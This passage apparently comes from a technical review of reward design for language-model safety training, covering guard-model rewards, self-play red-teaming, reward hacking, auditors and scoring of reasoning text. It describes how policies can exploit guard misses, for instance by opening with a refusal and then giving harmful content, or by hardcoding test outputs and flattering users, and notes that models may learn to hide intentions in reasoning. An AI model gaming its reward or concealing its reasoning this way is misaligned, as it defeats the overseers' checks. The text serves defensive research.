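|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful answer that the guard catches | −2 | 0 |
| Harmful answer that the guard misses | 0 | 2 |

When the guard labels the prompt correctly, a refusal earns more than any harmful answer, even one that the guard misses. The drawback is that a safe alternative earns no more than a missed harmful answer. The refusal term also does not discourage a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful content, because such a reply earns the full 2 if the guard labels it a safe refusal.

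### When a prompt has the wrong label

A wrong prompt label reverses the refusal term in Self-RedTeam. With equal amounts, even a harmful answer that the guard catches then earns as much as a refusal, and one that it misses earns 2 points more. For other amounts, suppose that the guard misses the harmful answer with probability m. The answer earns more than a refusal on average when

m > 1 − (amount for refusal / amount for harmlessness)

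If the refusal amount is half the harmlessness amount, the guard must miss the answer more than half the time. The guard may miss answers more often on mislabelled prompts, because a disguise that hides the harm in a request may also make it harder to recognise in the reply.

The attacker in Self-RedTeam can raise its reward by causing such errors. Its game reward is the opposite of the defender's, so if it disguises a harmful prompt well enough to mislead the guard, the defender gets less reward for refusing and the attacker gets more. A separate term discourages this by penalising the attacker when the guard labels the rewritten prompt differently from the original.

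*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses separate attacker and defender models, avoids part of this problem. The refusal term in its reward depends on the original prompt, so disguising that prompt cannot change the label. But the attacker's reward includes no check that the rewritten prompt keeps its meaning. If the attacker turns a harmful prompt into a harmless one, the defender gets a higher reward for refusing it than for answering it. AdvGame includes such a check and treats the defender's two replies as equal when the rewritten prompt has lost its original meaning.

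Mislabelled prompts can do more damage under the reward in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, which has no harm score for prompts labelled harmless. If a harmful prompt is in that group, even an openly harmful answer can receive a high reward unless the preference model scores it low. For example, if 1% of 1,000 prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful, three passes through the data with eight replies per prompt would produce 240 replies to harmful prompts with no safety check. Labelling a harmless prompt harmful is a milder error, because refusals and good answers then receive the same reward, whereas in Self-RedTeam refusals receive a higher reward than answers.

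When the prompts are fixed, checking them is much easier than checking replies, because people need to label each prompt only once. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, for example, used 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In methods with an attacker, the attacker rewrites prompts throughout training, so people can check the originals but only a sample of the rewritten ones.

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses prompt labels instead of a guard model's verdict on replies. For prompts labeled harmful, a program gives one reward for the correct format and another if the answer matches one of a set of refusal phrases. This leaves no guard model to exploit, but depending on how the program matches phrases, a reply that contains both an approved refusal and harmful content might still earn the full reward.

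### What the self-play results can show

Liu and colleagues prove that when neither the attacker nor the defender can improve its reward by changing strategy, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. The proof assumes that refusing always earns zero, so a defender whose reply earned a negative reward could do better by refusing. But "safe" here means only that the reward model scores the reply at zero or above. A harmful reply that the reward model fails to detect can score high, so the theorem doesn't rule out a defender that relies on such errors. *MAGIC* contains a similar theorem with the same limit.

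Liu and colleagues considered whether their results could reflect reward hacking and offered evidence from other judges. A policy trained with Qwen3Guard's verdicts did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard's, even when WildGuard was the evaluator. According to HarmBench's classifier, the success rate of attacks by PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak, fell from 30.5% for the starting Qwen2.5-7B model to 18.5% after training. For attacks spread over several messages, the rate fell from 88% to 80%, according to GPT-4o.

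This makes it unlikely that all the gains came from exploiting WildGuard, but it doesn't rule out exploits that work on several judges. In the audit by Eiras and colleagues, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of harmful replies written as stories. Liu and colleagues also cite benchmarks with fixed labels, such as XSTest. Those labels record which prompts a model should refuse, but the evaluator must still decide whether each reply is a refusal.

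Two sets of results in *MAGIC* show how much the choice of judge can matter. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on plain HarmBench prompts.

| Policy, based on Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3Guard as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |

The judges give nearly the same figure for the starting model but very different ones after training. MAGIC used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as its reward, and an exploit of Qwen3Guard would produce such a gap. However, the gap is larger for Self-RedTeam, which normally uses WildGuard. Both policies may have learned exploits that work on both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. GPT-4o may also judge the milder replies that remain after training more strictly, or the two tests may have differed in their prompts or settings. Human labels on the replies that only GPT-4o flagged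 would help distinguish these explanations.

### Retraining the guard

Once people have found an exploit, developers can add examples of it to the guard's training data. In the 2023 study of implied toxicity, this raised a classifier's recall on the policy's toxic replies from about 10% to 79%, but the researchers did not train a policy against the new classifier.

Beigi and colleagues ran such a test with reward models instead of guards. They trained a "hacker" model to find replies that one reward model scored too highly, retrained the reward model on those replies, and then trained a new policy against it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B appear below with those of their own method, which adds an auditor. Code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

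| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Reply length, tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining removed about 73% of the increase in sycophancy but only 46% of the increase in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues describe retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. Developers could repeat it during a run, but each round needs new labels, and the guard may forget earlier exploits unless its training data still includes them.

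The new examples should also include harmless replies from the same policy. If every new example is harmful, the guard may learn to flag the policy's usual style instead of the harm. Finding enough harmful replies that the guard missed can take a lot of reading. At a rate of 0.43%, people would have to read about 23,000 random replies to find 100. If an outside judge selected the replies and people confirmed 11% of its choices, they would have to read about 900, but the examples would include only misses that the judge could recognise.

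Developers can reduce some weaknesses without retraining. For instance, prompting GPT-4o-mini to grade only content made it much less sensitive to refusals at the start of a response. Such changes help only with weaknesses that developers already know about.

### Auditing the reward

The auditor in the last row of the table is a small network that takes as input the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before producing a score. The auditor estimates the probability A that a reply got its score without exploiting the reward model. The hacker and the auditor train against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The hacker's reward increases with both the reward model's score and A, so it learns to produce replies that mislead both models. The auditor learns to distinguish the hacker's replies from good ones.

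Developers then fix the auditor and train the policy on

adjusted reward = reward × A^γ

where γ controls how strongly a low A reduces the reward. In one test, Beigi and colleagues chose 500 good replies and 500 exploits that all had high rewards, with averages of 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor's average A was 0.89 for the good replies and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, a reply with A = 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward, while one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%.

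Multiplication would not work with the Qwen Team's hybrid reward, where a refusal scores −5. If the guard model misses a harmful answer and the auditor correctly gives it an A of 0.21, the answer's reward falls from 2 to about 0.09, still above the refusal's −5. Developers would have to subtract a penalty large enough to bring the exploit's reward below −5. The original formula would work as intended if the reward were either 1 or 0.

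The auditor also makes mistakes. On high-reward replies from Llama-3.1-8B, its error rates for good replies and for exploits were between about 4% and 9%. Its average AUC was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen good reply received a higher A than a randomly chosen exploit 82% of the time. Error rates as low as those for Llama-3.1-8B would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the average must come from different tests, and the low error rates may not hold more widely.

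No one appears to have published a test of this method on a guard's harm verdicts. The method needs the guard's internal activations, which are available for open models such as WildGuard but not for Jev. It may also need examples of the specific exploit. Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, but their AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when code gaming was involved, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Beigi and colleagues add that the method may fail when the error comes from the reward model's training data. If annotators labelled a certain kind of harmful reply as safe, the guard's activations might not distinguish it from harmless text.

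### Reconstructing what the policy learned

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from the finished policy instead. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes high-reward replies more likely than they were in the starting model, so what training rewarded can be inferred from the change in a reply's probability. The researchers mix one reply from the trained policy with four from the starting model and train a network to pick out the trained policy's reply. They use the network's score as an estimate of the learned reward.

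A second network divides this score into features, such as a particular refusal phrase or a habit of repeating points. The researchers select the features that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking, then continue training the policy with a penalty on them. In their safety test, where the problem was excessive caution, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful prompts rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

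The method works only after training has finished and needs about 100 to 500 known examples, so it suits exploits that people have already found. Rare misses are also difficult for it. A miss that occurs in 0.43% of replies would appear only about 215 times in 50,000 replies from the trained policy, and Beigi and colleagues saw little further improvement beyond 50,000. Annotators could still use the features that became much more common during training to decide where to look, even before anyone has confirmed an exploit.

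### Scoring the reasoning text

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning may also contain harmful content. The Qwen Team's rewards require the guard to pass both the reasoning and the answer, because a harmless answer offers little protection if a user can read harmful instructions in the reasoning.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is to hide a model's reasoning from graders. The argument is that a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to conceal its intentions there, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Several of the methods above also leave the reasoning unscored, but for other reasons. In Self-RedTeam, this lets the attacker and defender plan without seeing each other's plans. Zhang and colleagues left the reasoning unscored in *AlphaAlign* so that the model would use its own understanding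 of safety to reach the right answer.

If the guard scores the policy's reasoning, the policy can exploit the guard's misses there too. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct incentive to do so, but openly harmful reasoning can then go unpunished. Developers can include the reasoning in regular human checks without using the resulting labels in the reward, and they can hide it from users or filter it separately.
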